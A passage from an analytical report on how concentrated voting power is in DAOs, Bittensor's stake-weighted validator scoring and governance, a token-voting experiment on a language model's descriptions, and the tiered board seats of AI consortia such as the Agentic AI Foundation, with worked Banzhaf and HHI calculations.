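| 45% | $4.5 million | $0.25 million | $4.75 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| 80% | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |

In this example, an owner with 45 percent is the most dangerous, because someone with 10 percent would have to buy too many votes and someone with 80 percent would suffer most of the damage. Han and colleagues therefore predict that growth falls as ownership becomes more concentrated but recovers when concentration is extreme. In the model, too, staking makes a harmful proposal more expensive.

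The reassuring part of this result applies only to people who own the tokens they vote with. A delegate with 80 percent of the votes and no tokens would lose nothing when the price fell. Such a delegate, or an AI consortium board member whose vote doesn't come from ownership, might still hold back out of conscience or fear of losing delegations, but the model includes neither restraint.

### Whether concentrated DAOs grow more slowly

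Han and colleagues tested their predictions on 570 DAOs that voted on Snapshot, a website for voting outside the blockchain, between July 2020 and September 2024. For each week, they calculated the HHI of the votes cast and compared it with the following week's growth in the assets people had deposited with the DAO's service. They compared each DAO mainly with itself at other times, so permanent differences between DAOs can't explain the result.

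They report that a one-standard-deviation increase in the HHI goes with weekly growth 3.9 percentage points lower. This seems to overstate their own estimate, which has two parts:

change in weekly growth = −0.143 × HHI + 0.107 × HHI²

The 3.9 points come from the first part of the formula alone. The whole formula gives a decrease of 1.2 points when the HHI rises by one standard deviation from its average, from 0.32 to about 0.60. That would still be a serious effect, since deposits in the sample shrank by an average of 0.9 percent a week. Growth is lowest at an HHI of 0.67, and most observed values are below that.

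A bigger difficulty is that the HHI of votes cast also depends on turnout. Ordinary users who lose interest in a service may stop voting before they withdraw their deposits. The HHI would then rise before growth fell, even if no large owner did anything harmful. The regressions control for a DAO's size and token price but not for its number of voters, and half of the weekly observations had an average of 28 voters or fewer.

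The researchers try to isolate the effect of ownership by using airdrops, in which a DAO gives away tokens to current or potential users. The HHI fell by about 0.07 after airdrops, and the researchers repeated the analysis using the HHI predicted from airdrops, size and price. But an airdrop also attracts users directly, because people like free tokens, so faster growth afterward may not be due to more dispersed votes.

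They describe the results of this test as similar, yet the HHI at which growth is lowest falls from 0.67 to 0.17. The average predicted HHI should be close to the actual average of 0.32. At that level, the airdrop version implies that more concentration would go with *faster* growth. The test supports the curved shape the model predicts, but not the claim that most DAOs would grow faster if their votes were less concentrated.

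In weeks when the three largest voters cast less than half of the votes, a higher HHI went with clearly slower growth. The researchers detected no such effect in weeks when those voters cast at least half, which make up almost four fifths of the observations in that analysis. This is consistent with the model, because owners who already have control also bear more of the damage. But someone worried about three people controlling a DAO would expect to see harm in the weeks when those three cast at least half of the votes.

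### Why concentration and size may look unrelated

Madhwal and colleagues, by contrast, detected no link between the HHI and token value in their 28 DAOs, though they would probably have missed any correlation weaker than about 0.5. When they used each token's average price over its trading history, they could include 44 DAOs. In this larger group, DAOs where the top ten delegates had more of the votes tended to be worth less, with a correlation of −0.41. The HHI showed a weaker link in the same direction, which nearly disappeared when they controlled for the number of delegates.

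That adjustment may hide a real effect. If concentrated power discourages people from becoming delegates, some of its harm comes from reducing the number of delegates, and holding that number constant removes this harm from the estimate. But the number may be low because a DAO is young or unpopular, in which case the adjustment is right. A single snapshot can't distinguish these cases. It also leaves out DAOs that failed and disappeared, which might have been more concentrated than the survivors.

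The two studies are compatible because they ask different questions. Han and colleagues ask whether a DAO grows more slowly after its votes become more concentrated, while Madhwal and colleagues ask whether concentrated DAOs are worth less. A DAO could be valuable because it entered the market early and still be losing users to a better-governed rival. The weekly data are better suited to finding an effect because they show the order of events, but their measure mixes ownership with turnout. Concentration plausibly slows growth in some DAOs, but neither study gives a reliable estimate of how much.

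Token returns don't settle the matter either. Madhwal and colleagues found that, after accounting for Bitcoin's price, concentration and the number of delegates explained almost none of the monthly changes in token prices. But investors can see how concentrated a DAO is before they buy. If they expect bad governance, they will pay less from the start, and later returns may be normal.

### Telling capacity from capture

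A delegate who can meet a quorum alone, or who is decisive in 14 of 16 combinations, has the capacity to control decisions. Capture means using that capacity to steer the organization for one's own benefit. The Pirate Party's super-voters mostly voted with the majority, so they used much less of their capacity than they could have. Madhwal and colleagues treat their own figures as measures of exposure, and argue that showing manipulation requires evidence about a particular proposal, such as a side payment or a loan of tokens linked to the vote.

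By that standard, the case for capture at Compound is incomplete. alextnetto.eth and colleagues called the DAO captured at the time, and the public records support part of their argument. The records show how many votes each side had and that the group asking for the money would also have managed it. But the evidence linking the Bybit accounts is their similar behavior, and only Bybit would know whether one person controlled them. Nobody has publicly traced the other 357,000 votes in favor, which may have come from the same group or from holders who liked the proposal.

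The harm is uncertain too, because the transfer never happened. The Golden Boys had advertised returns of about 10 percent a year, and Colligan told Haig that most of the alternatives his team was considering started at 15 to 20 percent. Making a poor investment would not be theft, but it would be a reason to ask why anyone without a stake in the vault would vote for it.

A fuller test would need every account's vote on a series of contested proposals, the owners behind the accounts, and any payments made or delegations changed shortly before a vote. Researchers could then remove one owner's votes, see which results change, and check whether the actual results in those cases benefited that owner at others' expense. The order of votes would also help. *When Blockholders Vote* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study whether large holders vote early to lead others or wait to learn from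 them. If smaller voters copy a large holder's early vote, a count of the results decided by the holder's own votes would understate its influence.

Even complete voting records would omit proposals that nobody submitted because a large voter was sure to block them. To find those, researchers would have to read forum discussions and interview people who gave up on submitting a proposal. To study an AI consortium, they would first need the board to publish how each member voted.

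## AI projects and experiments that use token, stake or delegated votes

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to supply AI services, is the closest thing in AI to a large DAO. Holders of its token delegate their stake, and researchers have measured how concentrated that stake is. In an online experiment, 114 people voted with tokens on how a language model should behave. Two technical standards for AI agents, one open and one led by companies, are useful for comparison because they are in use but neither is governed by token votes. AI agents that vote on behalf of token holders have only been proposed.

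### How stake steers rewards in Bittensor

Bittensor consists of *subnets*, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or translating. Miners do the work, and validators test and score it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) explains how the scores turn into payments in the network's token, TAO. In the period studied, miners received 41 percent of the new tokens, validators and the people who staked with them received another 41 percent, and the subnet's owner received 18 percent.

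Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, so scoring is a stake-weighted vote that repeats about every 72 minutes. For each miner j, the software first finds a ceiling cⱼ, the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. It lowers any score above the ceiling and adds up the results, weighted by stake:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, cⱼ)

Here Sᵢ is validator i's stake and Wᵢⱼ is the score that validator gave miner j. Miner j is paid in proportion to Rⱼ. The table shows three validators scoring one miner.

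| Validator | Stake | Score given | Score counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 25% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only 45 percent of the stake supports A's high score, so the software caps it at 0.3, and the miner's total is 27.5. If A gains five points of stake from each of the others, the cap rises to 0.8 and the total to 55.5. The rule stops a minority from inflating a miner's pay, but a validator with half the stake can inflate it freely. Smaller validators also have a reason to imitate larger ones, because they earn more when their scores match the stake-weighted result.

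Holders of Bittensor's token, TAO, who don't run a validator can stake with one. Their stake adds to the validator's weight, and they receive a share of its earnings after a commission. They can later move to another validator, just as Uniswap's token holders can change delegates. Delegating at Uniswap pays nothing in itself, but Bittensor's stakers need a validator to earn a return, so they may choose the one that pays best even if another is a better judge of AI services.

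### How concentrated the stake was

Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, collected daily records covering 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of the wallets could together have formed a majority.

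These percentages make Bittensor look more concentrated than DAOs, mainly because it has so many wallets. Most belong to miners, whose own stake does not affect scoring. The average subnet had at least 1,900 wallets over the whole period, so its top 1 percent was about 19 wallets or more. By comparison, ten delegates held 98 percent of the delegated votes in the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied.

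The HHI, which small accounts hardly affect, gives a different picture.

| Votes or stake measured | Median HHI | Equally concentrated as |
|---|---|---|
| Bittensor, all wallets in a subnet | 0.089 | 11 equal holders |
| Bittensor, validators only | 0.060 | 17 equal holders |
| DAOs, delegated votes | 0.252 | 4 equal holders |

By this measure, a typical subnet was less concentrated than a typical DAO. The comparison is rough, because the records cover different periods and one company could run several validators. Lui and Sun leave the effects of delegation to future research. Their figures don't separate the stake that large validators owned from the stake that others delegated to them, so it is unclear whether these validators' power came from their own wealth or from their popularity with delegators.

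Subnets with more wallets had a lower HHI (correlation −0.67), and so did older subnets (−0.59). The HHI leveled off near 0.08 after about six months. In the Pirate Party, by contrast, inequality between voters grew over time. New subnets seem to start out controlled by a few people and then attract others, although this is inferred from comparing subnets of different ages, not from following each one as it grows.

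Lui and Sun also conclude that earnings depend far more on stake than on performance. For validators, the correlation between stake and rewards was about 0.80 to 0.95, as expected, because the rules pay them according to stake. For miners, the same correlation was 0.50 to 0.80, while the correlation between rewards and a "trust" score was only 0.10 to 0.30.

The result for miners is harder to interpret. A miner's own stake isn't part of the formula for miners' pay, so higher rewards may lead to larger stakes rather than the reverse, if successful miners leave their earnings staked. Also, the trust score measures agreement among validators rather than the quality of the work.

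The researchers recommend capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their calculations, a majority would then require about 20 percent of wallets instead of 1 or 2 percent. But they apply the cap to existing wallets and don't account for owners who could avoid it by spreading their stake over several wallets.

### Who decides Bittensor's rules in 2026

Stake once counted in two other decisions. One was how to divide new tokens among the subnets, which the 64 largest validators determined by vote until February 2025. Bittensor then abolished that vote. Under the 2026 rules listed in Bittensor's *Releases*, each subnet's share is based on the market price of its own token, called alpha.

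The other decision was whether to change the software. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes a senate of the top delegates. More than half of its members had to approve any change proposed by the Triumvirate, three employees of the Opentensor Foundation. Taostats' *Senate* presents this as representative, with token holders having a voice through the senator they had staked with.

Bittensor's senate no longer exists. "There is no on-chain voting today," according to Bittensor's *Governance* guide, and the Triumvirate controls software changes through three foundation keys. TAO holders can influence who gets paid but can't vote on the rules. In the terms used for DAOs, this part of Bittensor is an oligarchy rather than a plutocracy, because control of the keys doesn't depend on wealth.

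Bittensor intends to bring voting back. Under its *Governance Plan* (2026), an appointed group of up to 20 people would submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve them. Up to 32 reviewers could then object. Sixteen would qualify through their stake, and sixteen by owning the subnets with the highest token prices. A proposal would take effect within two days unless at least 51 percent of the reviewers voted against it.

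If the percentage applies to all 32 reviewers, it takes 17 votes to stop a proposal, so neither group of 16 could stop one alone. If half of the reviewers didn't vote, the other half couldn't stop a proposal even if they all opposed it. Low turnout would therefore give power to the Triumvirate, whereas in a DAO it gives power to whoever votes. The plan isn't in operation, and the list of upgrades through October 2026 doesn't include it.

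Bittensor has also tried to make its validators compete. Holders can stake TAO in the *root network*, where they choose among up to 64 validators and earn a share of new tokens from all subnets. *Root Reborn* (2026), Bittensor's release notes for a July upgrade, reports that the root network held 48.7 percent of all TAO ever issued. It describes the same kind of feedback as models of liquid delegation do: "stake gravitates to size, and size compounds."

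Before the upgrade, a new validator needed more stake than the existing validator with the least. Now it pays a fee that starts at 1 TAO, worth about $189 at the time. But stake still affects which validators keep their places. According to Bittensor's *Root Reborn* guide, when all 64 places are full, a newcomer replaces the validator with the least stake, excluding recent arrivals.

Bittensor expects stakers to move to validators with better returns. The release notes don't give each validator's share of the stake, so they don't show whether concentration has fallen. A public ranking by returns could also draw stake to a new favorite, much as visible delegation counts attracted more delegations in simulations.

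The guide also describes a default that can make delegation transitive. When a validator joins the root network, the software passes all of the validator's stake weight on each subnet to that subnet's owner, unless the validator has opted out. A holder's stake can therefore increase the scoring power of an owner the holder never chose. An owner who receives weight from many validators could become a super-voter on their own subnet. The guide doesn't report how many validators opt out, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

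### Taking over a subnet with 18 percent

Since 2026, locked tokens can also decide who owns a subnet. Holders lock alpha and build up *conviction*, a score that they can assign to their own account or to someone else's. Bittensor's *Conviction locks* gives the formula for a permanent lock. Starting from zero, it becomes:

c = m × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here m is the number of tokens locked, t is the time since locking, and τ is about 43 days at the current setting. Conviction reaches 63 percent of m after 43 days and 90 percent after about 100. At Curve, a lock carries its full weight from the first day. Bittensor's rule makes a sudden takeover harder, but it also favors the current owner, whose locks count in full immediately.

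Once a subnet is a year old, its ownership passes to the account with the most conviction, if that conviction exceeds 18 percent of the eligible tokens. In the guide's example, 6 million tokens are eligible and a validator locks 1.2 million. By the formula, the validator's conviction would pass the threshold of 1.08 million after about 100 days. Several smaller holders could also reach the threshold by assigning their conviction to one challenger.

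An earlier version of the rule counted everyone's conviction toward the threshold, so the current owner's locks could help a challenger qualify, just as votes against a DAO proposal can help it reach a quorum. Bittensor changed this in August.

Locking began in May only as a signal of commitment, with takeovers switched off, according to TAO Daily's *Conviction is live. Here's how to track which subnets are locking up*. The current guide describes takeovers as part of the network's regular operation. Ownership became more valuable in October, when owners gained the right to set how their subnet divides its new tokens. They can take up to 33 percent but must leave at least 33 percent for miners. A single account with less than a fifth of the tokens can thus gain control over this division.

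Another planned change, an optional Bittensor system called Null Consensus, would concentrate control over scoring. It would apparently set miners' pay by the scores of the validator with the most stake. In the example with three validators, A could decide the miner's score with 45 percent of the stake. Neither this rule nor the takeover threshold requires anyone to own or attract a majority.

### An experiment with votes on a model's behavior

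In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, a paper from the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Sharma, Potter and colleagues tested token voting on a decision about AI. They interviewed ten journalists and media specialists about interpreting political videos. They then recruited 114 US adults who used generative AI and showed them GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed it with a chatbot and with each other, then had 48 hours to vote on how to improve such descriptions.

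The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in voting method and in how tokens were distributed. In weighted voting, each token counted as one vote, while in quadratic voting, the number of votes was the square root of the number of tokens spent on an option, so four tokens gave two votes. In two of the groups, everyone had the same number of tokens, and in the other two, a fifth of the participants had 80 percent of the tokens, to imitate the advantage of early adopters.

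If six people in a group of 30 hold 80 percent of the tokens, each of them could have 16 times as many tokens as each of the other 24. When everyone spends all their tokens on a single option, weighted voting gives the six 80 percent of the votes. Under quadratic voting, each of the six has only four times as many votes as each of the others, and together they have half the votes. That is still far more than the 20 percent they would have if everyone held the same number of tokens.

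The table shows how participants divided their tokens on average. The rows don't add up to 100 percent, perhaps because some people didn't use all their tokens.

| Group | More specific facts | Speakers' emotions | User feedback | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 43% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 33% | 31% | 22% | 12% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 39% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
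| Weighted, 20/80 | 40% | 24% | 19% | 14% |

"More specific facts" came first in all four groups. Sharma and colleagues write that early adopters influenced the outcome by narrowing the gap between emotions and feedback. The figures can't establish this, because they count every participant equally, however many tokens each had. The gap was smaller in the 20/80 groups, but with 27 to 30 people per group, chance could easily explain the difference. A proper test would compare the weighted totals with the result if each person had one vote.

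The experiment is more informative about people's perceptions. On a five-point scale, participants in the equal-token groups rated political equality about 0.8 points higher than those in the unequal-token groups. Confidence that the distribution of power wouldn't lead to unexpected results was 0.5 points higher with quadratic voting and 0.4 points higher with equal tokens. However, the group with quadratic voting and unequal tokens gave the voting process as a whole the highest average rating. The researchers tested many attitudes, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

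Participants received their tokens from the researchers and couldn't buy more or delegate them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how votes become concentrated over time. It also avoids the main weakness of quadratic voting, which is that people can gain votes by splitting their tokens across accounts. Sixteen tokens are worth four votes in one account but sixteen votes when split across sixteen accounts. A body that knows who its members are could prevent this.

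### Unequal participation without token votes

*Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares two standards that help AI agents from different organizations work together. ERC-8004, an open Ethereum standard, lets agents find each other and establish trust through records on the blockchain. Agent2Agent is a communication protocol that Google started and later gave to the Linux Foundation.

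Anyone can take part in discussions of the ERC-8004 and Agent2Agent standards. ERC-8004 advances through discussion and rough consensus, without formal votes, token-based or otherwise, although Wang and Zhang present it as an example of DAO governance. At Agent2Agent, an eight-seat committee of company representatives has binding authority.

The researchers collected 4,323 contributions to public discussions and mapped which participants had interacted.

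| Measure | ERC-8004 | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions analyzed | 142 | 4,181 |
| Participants in the network | 67 | 771 |
| Gini coefficient of interactions | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Share of the three most active people | 32.3% | 14.9% |

The three most active people at ERC-8004 came from the crypto projects MetaMask, Hats Protocol and The Graph. At Agent2Agent, two came from Google and one from Microsoft. The top three at Agent2Agent averaged about 38 times as many interactions as the average participant, compared with about 7 times at ERC-8004. The top three had a larger share of all interactions at ERC-8004, but it had far fewer participants (67).

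The Gini coefficients are almost equal, but both include many people with no recorded interactions. Without these people, the coefficients would fall to roughly 0.5 for ERC-8004 and 0.6 for Agent2Agent, and participation would still be unequal.

Wang and Zhang say their network connects everyone who posted in the same thread. Most ERC-8004 contributions come from a single forum thread, which should produce one large connected group, yet they report 43 separate groups without explaining why. They may have counted something narrower, such as direct replies, so the exact network figures deserve caution.

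Still, neither standard uses token votes, so they can't explain why a few people do most of the talking in both. Wang and Zhang point to similar inequality in volunteer software projects such as Apache and Mozilla. Time, reputation and an employer willing to pay for the work are plausible reasons. An AI body that avoided tokens should still expect a small group to dominate its discussions.

But this doesn't rule out tokens as a cause of concentrated *votes*. The most active person in Agent2Agent's forum can't outvote the committee, whereas someone with half of the votes in a DAO can win without posting anything. If the committee's eight members have one vote each, its HHI is 0.125 and a majority takes five of them, however unequal the public discussion is. Influence over the text of ERC-8004 isn't control either, since developers deployed the standard's main contracts on Ethereum in January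 2026, while it was still a draft.

Looking at one standard may also understate the influence of people who work on several. In *Revisiting Sustainability by Design in AI Protocol Governance* (2026), Wang and Zhang added discussions of related Ethereum proposals, for a total of 34. Participation remained concentrated, but the largest connected group grew from 33 to 92 percent of participants because many contributors appeared in more than one discussion.

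### AI agents that vote for token holders

Vitalik Buterin proposed in February 2026 that token holders use personal AI agents to vote in DAOs, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post promoting a rival system. Each agent would learn from its owner's past actions. He wants to address low turnout and DAOs' dependence on large holders. BeTrueCore agrees that these are problems but wants people to cast their own votes, with encryption to protect them from social pressure.

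Such agents could help where a small group wins because others don't vote. The Golden Boys won at Compound with less than 7 percent of all tokens, and they would have lost if agents had voted against them on behalf of most other owners. But the agents wouldn't change who owns the tokens, so a few holders who own most of them would still have a majority of the votes even if everyone voted.

If each token holder has a personal agent instead of sharing an AI delegate with many others, no delegate appears to gain votes. However, agents built on the same model might make the same mistakes or respond in the same way to a misleading proposal. The company that supplied the model could then influence more votes than any human delegate, while the voting records would show thousands of independent voters.

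Using delegated votes to govern AI models is also still an idea in this literature. Hall suggests using them for AI oversight, and Sharma and colleagues mention liquid democracy among the methods that DAOs could bring to AI, but their experiment did not include it.

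## Seats sold by membership tier in AI developer consortia

Companies that develop AI already manage some shared technology together, voting through board seats instead of tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) manages the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets AI agents use outside tools such as databases and email. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025, when it set up the AAIF with OpenAI, Google and other companies. The AAIF is a *directed fund* of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. Members pay fees into the fund, and a governing board controls the budget and reviews proposals to add projects. The AAIF had six projects by October 2026 (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, *From TCP/IP to MCP*, 2026).

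### What each tier of membership buys

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sells three tiers of membership and offers a fourth free to approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies. The fees in the table come from its membership page and apply to organizations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay up to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Fee | Seats on the governing board | Seats on the technical committee |
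|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One per member | One per member |
| Gold | $200,000 | One shared by all Gold members | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff | None | None |
| Associate | Free | None | None |

All paying members also get a seat on an outreach committee, which handles marketing. Silver members can chair working groups and nominate people to committees, but the working groups only make proposals to the board and the technical committee.

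In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation reported 305 members. Eight are Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least 30 organizations have joined as Gold members. Shopify was one of the first, and 18 more joined in February, four in May and seven in October.

At these prices, 30 Gold members would pay $6 million in total and the eight Platinum members $2.8 million. The Gold tier would contribute more than twice as much money but have an eighth as many seats, so votes aren't proportional to fees. Paying more helps a member only if it moves them into a higher tier.

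### Eight seats out of nine

The Platinum members make up 2.6 percent of the membership and hold 89 percent of the board seats. This gap has widened as the AAIF has grown. David Nalley of AWS, the board's chair, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that 97 new members had brought the total to 146, which implies 49 members before that. The eight Platinum members were 16 percent of those 49 and held the same eight seats.

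The board looks much less concentrated than a typical DAO on the same measures. Its nine equal votes give an HHI of 0.11 and a Nakamoto coefficient of 5, compared with 0.25 and 2 for delegated votes in the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied.

These figures assume that each seat carries one vote and that a simple majority decides. Two other Linux Foundation funds for AI software, the PyTorch Foundation and LF AI & Data, use simple majorities for ordinary decisions, so a simple majority is a reasonable guess for the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). An earlier version of the AAIF's *Members* page listed "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" under Platinum only, which may just mean that Gold members don't vote individually.

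The figures also treat the eight companies as independent. If they always voted together, the HHI would be 0.80 and the Nakamoto coefficient would be 1. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell competing AI models, so they probably disagree about some technical questions and about which projects to admit. But all eight have an interest in keeping the number of Platinum seats small, so they probably vote together more often on who else gets a seat than on which projects to admit.

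Absences could lower the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. The PyTorch Foundation's charter of February 2025 requires members with a majority of the voting power to attend a meeting, and a majority of the votes there decides. On a nine-seat board, five members could meet and three could pass a proposal. Electronic votes need a majority of all members, which would be five. If the Agentic AI Foundation has the same rules, three companies could decide for its 305 members, but only if four others were absent. Its *Governing Board* page listed seven Platinum representatives and one Gold representative in July 2026, and nobody for Block. The seat may have been empty, or the list may have been incomplete.

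### One vote for thirty organizations

The Gold seat resembles fixed-term delegation. Gold members nominate candidates, an election fills the seat, and the winner represents all Gold members. But the AAIF's list of Gold benefits includes none of the rights members would have under liquid delegation, such as voting directly or taking their vote back.

The list omits the length of the term and who votes in the election. The second omission matters more, because the voters may not be the Gold members. At the PyTorch Foundation, Gold members nominate candidates for their board seats, and the existing board picks the winners. If the AAIF did the same, the Platinum companies would choose who represents the Gold members, and calling the seat a delegation would be misleading.

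Zhong Wu of Shopify took the Gold seat in January 2026 and still held it in July. The AAIF announced the other 29 known Gold members between February and October, so most of them probably had no say in choosing him. Nalley says Wu's arrival strengthens the AAIF's "commitment to inclusive, community-driven governance". Bucknall and colleagues dispute this because comparable foundations give lower tiers more seats.

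Under liquid delegation with one vote per member, Wu would be a super-voter. Thirty Gold members would give him 30 votes, while all the Platinum members together would have eight. On the AAIF's board he casts one vote however many organizations he represents. The tiers therefore prevent the accumulation of votes that occurred in the Pirate Party, but they do so by giving most members' votes very little weight.

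Suppose 31 Gold members instruct their representative by majority vote, and everyone decides by coin flip. One Gold member determines the instruction only if the other 30 split evenly, which happens 14 percent of the time. The Gold seat then determines the result only if the Platinum members split four to four, which happens 27 percent of the time. Both happen together about 4 percent of the time:

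C(30,15)/2³⁰ × C(8,4)/2⁸ ≈ 0.144 × 0.273 ≈ 0.04

A Platinum member's vote decides the outcome 27 percent of the time. The Gold fee is 57 percent of the Platinum fee, but in this example it buys about a seventh of a Platinum member's voting power. Even that overstates a Gold member's power, because nothing in the published benefits obliges the representative to follow instructions.

A single vote also can't reflect disagreement among the members it represents. If 16 Gold members favor a proposal and 14 oppose it, their representative has to cast the whole vote one way or abstain. Convex, by contrast, splits its votes at Curve in proportion to its holders' votes.

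### The limit of eight Platinum members

The AAIF's charter caps Platinum membership at eight, and the same eight members have held the places since the launch, so the membership page marks the tier as "Not Available". JPMorgan Chase and Ant Group, both Gold members, could presumably afford another $150,000, but they can't buy seats of their own.

The limit on Platinum seats makes the AAIF less plutocratic and more oligarchic. Members needed money to get one, but money is no longer enough because the founders took the seats first. In a DAO, a newcomer with enough money can buy tokens and outvote the founders.

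Bucknall and colleagues write that other directed funds have no such limit. This is true of the two they use for comparison, but the charter of FINOS (2024), a Linux Foundation fund for financial software, initially caps the entire board at 22 representatives, which also limits the space for Platinum members. The AAIF is unusual in how low its limit is and how little of the board it leaves to everyone else.

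Abolishing the limit on Platinum seats wouldn't help the lower tiers. If 12 more companies bought Platinum seats, the Gold representative would have one vote out of 21. Each founder's share would fall from 11 to 5 percent, but the voting power they lost would go to other companies able to pay $350,000.

### The three-year veto

During a three-year "startup period", Platinum members that contributed projects can veto charter amendments, new rules or policies, the admission of projects, and any increase in the number of Platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues identify these members as Anthropic, which contributed MCP; Block, which contributed the agent software goose; and OpenAI, which contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. If the period began at the launch, it will end in December 2028.

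The Banzhaf index shows how much the veto changes each seat's voting power. For each seat, the other eight can vote yes or no in 256 combinations. The table assumes that a proposal needs five votes to pass and, where the veto applies, the support of all three contributors.

| Seat | Decisive, ordinary decision | Index | Decisive, with the veto | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Block or OpenAI (each) | 70 | 11% | 57 | 28% |
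| Any of the other six (each) | 70 | 11% | 5 | 2.5% |

On an ordinary decision, a seat is decisive when the other eight split evenly. With the veto, Anthropic is decisive whenever Block, OpenAI and at least two of the other six members support the proposal. Google is decisive only when the three contributors and exactly one other member support it. The three contributors together have 85 percent of the index but a third of the votes.

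Like the two-thirds rule in the earlier example, the veto makes it harder for anyone to pass a proposal, including the three companies that hold it. It protects the existing arrangements, which favor the Platinum members. Lower tiers that ask for seats must also avoid a veto from each of the three companies.

The technical committee has one representative from each Platinum member and none from Gold members. It sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. It meets every two weeks and records its meetings, which anyone can watch. Other members can therefore see how it reaches decisions, but they have no vote.

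### How other foundations divide their boards

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation's fund for software that runs on large networks of computers, also sells Platinum, Gold and Silver memberships. The CNCF charter (2015), updated in December 2023, gives Gold members one representative for every five members and Silver members one for every ten, up to three per tier. Four more seats go to the chair of the technical committee, the chair of a board for organizations that use the software, and two developers from CNCF projects.

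The PyTorch Foundation supports PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building AI models. Its January 2026 charter gives Gold members one board seat for every three Gold members, with no maximum. Silver members get one seat for every ten Silver members, up to three seats. The technical council also has a seat, and the board may give one to Associate members.

The next table applies each foundation's rules to the AAIF's membership, assuming exactly 30 Gold members. The AAIF announced at least 139 new Silver members in 2026, enough for the maximum of three Silver seats.

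| Seats | AAIF rules | CNCF rules | PyTorch rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gold | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Silver | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Associate | 0 | 0 | 1 at most |
| Developers, users and technical bodies | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 18 | 23 |
| Platinum share | 89% | 44% | 35% |

Under either alternative, the Platinum members would lose their majority. But neither the CNCF nor the PyTorch Foundation limits the number of Platinum members, so the balance on their boards depends on how many companies pay for the top tier. Under CNCF rules, all the other seats total at most ten, so 11 Platinum members would form a majority.

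More seats for lower tiers also don't guarantee more independence. At the PyTorch Foundation, the board chooses the Gold and Silver representatives from the members' nominees. If Platinum members have a majority on the board, they can fill the other seats with the nominees they find most agreeable. CNCF's lower tiers elect their own representatives, so its six Gold and Silver seats may check Platinum members' power more than PyTorch's 13 would. CNCF's *Governing Board* page lists a developer representative from Red Hat as chair and the Gold representative from Ericsson as vice chair. At the AAIF, the chair and treasurer come from Platinum members.

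The CNCF sells board seats, but its charter rejects "pay-to-play" decision-making. These are partly reconciled by the board leaving technical decisions to a separate committee of 11. The board elects six members, user organizations elect two, project maintainers elect one, and the committee itself picks the last two. Six is a majority, so a united board could still have considerable influence over the committee. However, no group of related companies can hold more than two of the seats, and a vote requires eight members to be present.

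CNCF also lets startups with less than $50 million in revenue buy Platinum membership at Silver prices for up to five years if the board considers their technology strategically important. This makes wealth matter less, but the board still decides who qualifies.

Voting rights at LF AI & Data differ by body. According to its *LF AI Data Foundation Election Process and Guidelines* (2024), only Premier members, the top tier, vote in the outreach committee. On the board, Premier members vote alongside representatives of General members and the chair of the technical council. In other committees, every member company gets one vote, provided its representative has attended at least three of the last four meetings. This attendance rule avoids counting absentees, but it also favors companies that can pay someone to attend.

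All these bodies belong to the Linux Foundation and copy parts of each other's charters, so they show how much rules vary within one group of consortia, not across the industry. But they also show that the AAIF could have given lower tiers more seats and still charged for membership.

### How Meta's extra votes expired

Special rights for a founder can be temporary. Meta developed PyTorch, and the PyTorch Foundation's 2025 charter records how Meta's extra votes were to shrink. For one year from September 2022, Meta had 1.2 times as many votes as all the other members together. For one year from September 2024, it had 0.8 times as many. From September 2025, it was to have one vote, like every other member. The charter doesn't cover the year from September 2023.

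Suppose the other members had ten votes in total throughout.

| Period starting | Meta's votes | Meta's share | Other votes Meta needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 12 | 55% | 0 |
| September 2024 | 8 | 44% | 2 |
| September 2025 | 1 | 9% | 5 |

In the first period, Meta alone could form a quorum and pass any ordinary decision. It kept most of this power after its share fell below half of the votes. With eight of the 18 votes, Meta needed only two allies to pass a decision, while the others could win without Meta only if all ten agreed. Meta's votes decided the outcome in 1,012 of the 1,024 possible combinations of the other votes, or 99 percent. Meta lost most of its power only in the last step.

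Amending the charter took the Linux Foundation's approval and two thirds of the votes, or 12 out of 18 in this example. Meta would have needed four votes besides its own to extend its privilege, so it couldn't cancel the schedule alone. The AAIF's veto also has an end date, but the Platinum members' eight seats don't. When the veto expires, the rest of the membership will still have one vote out of nine.

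### Who controls the protocol itself

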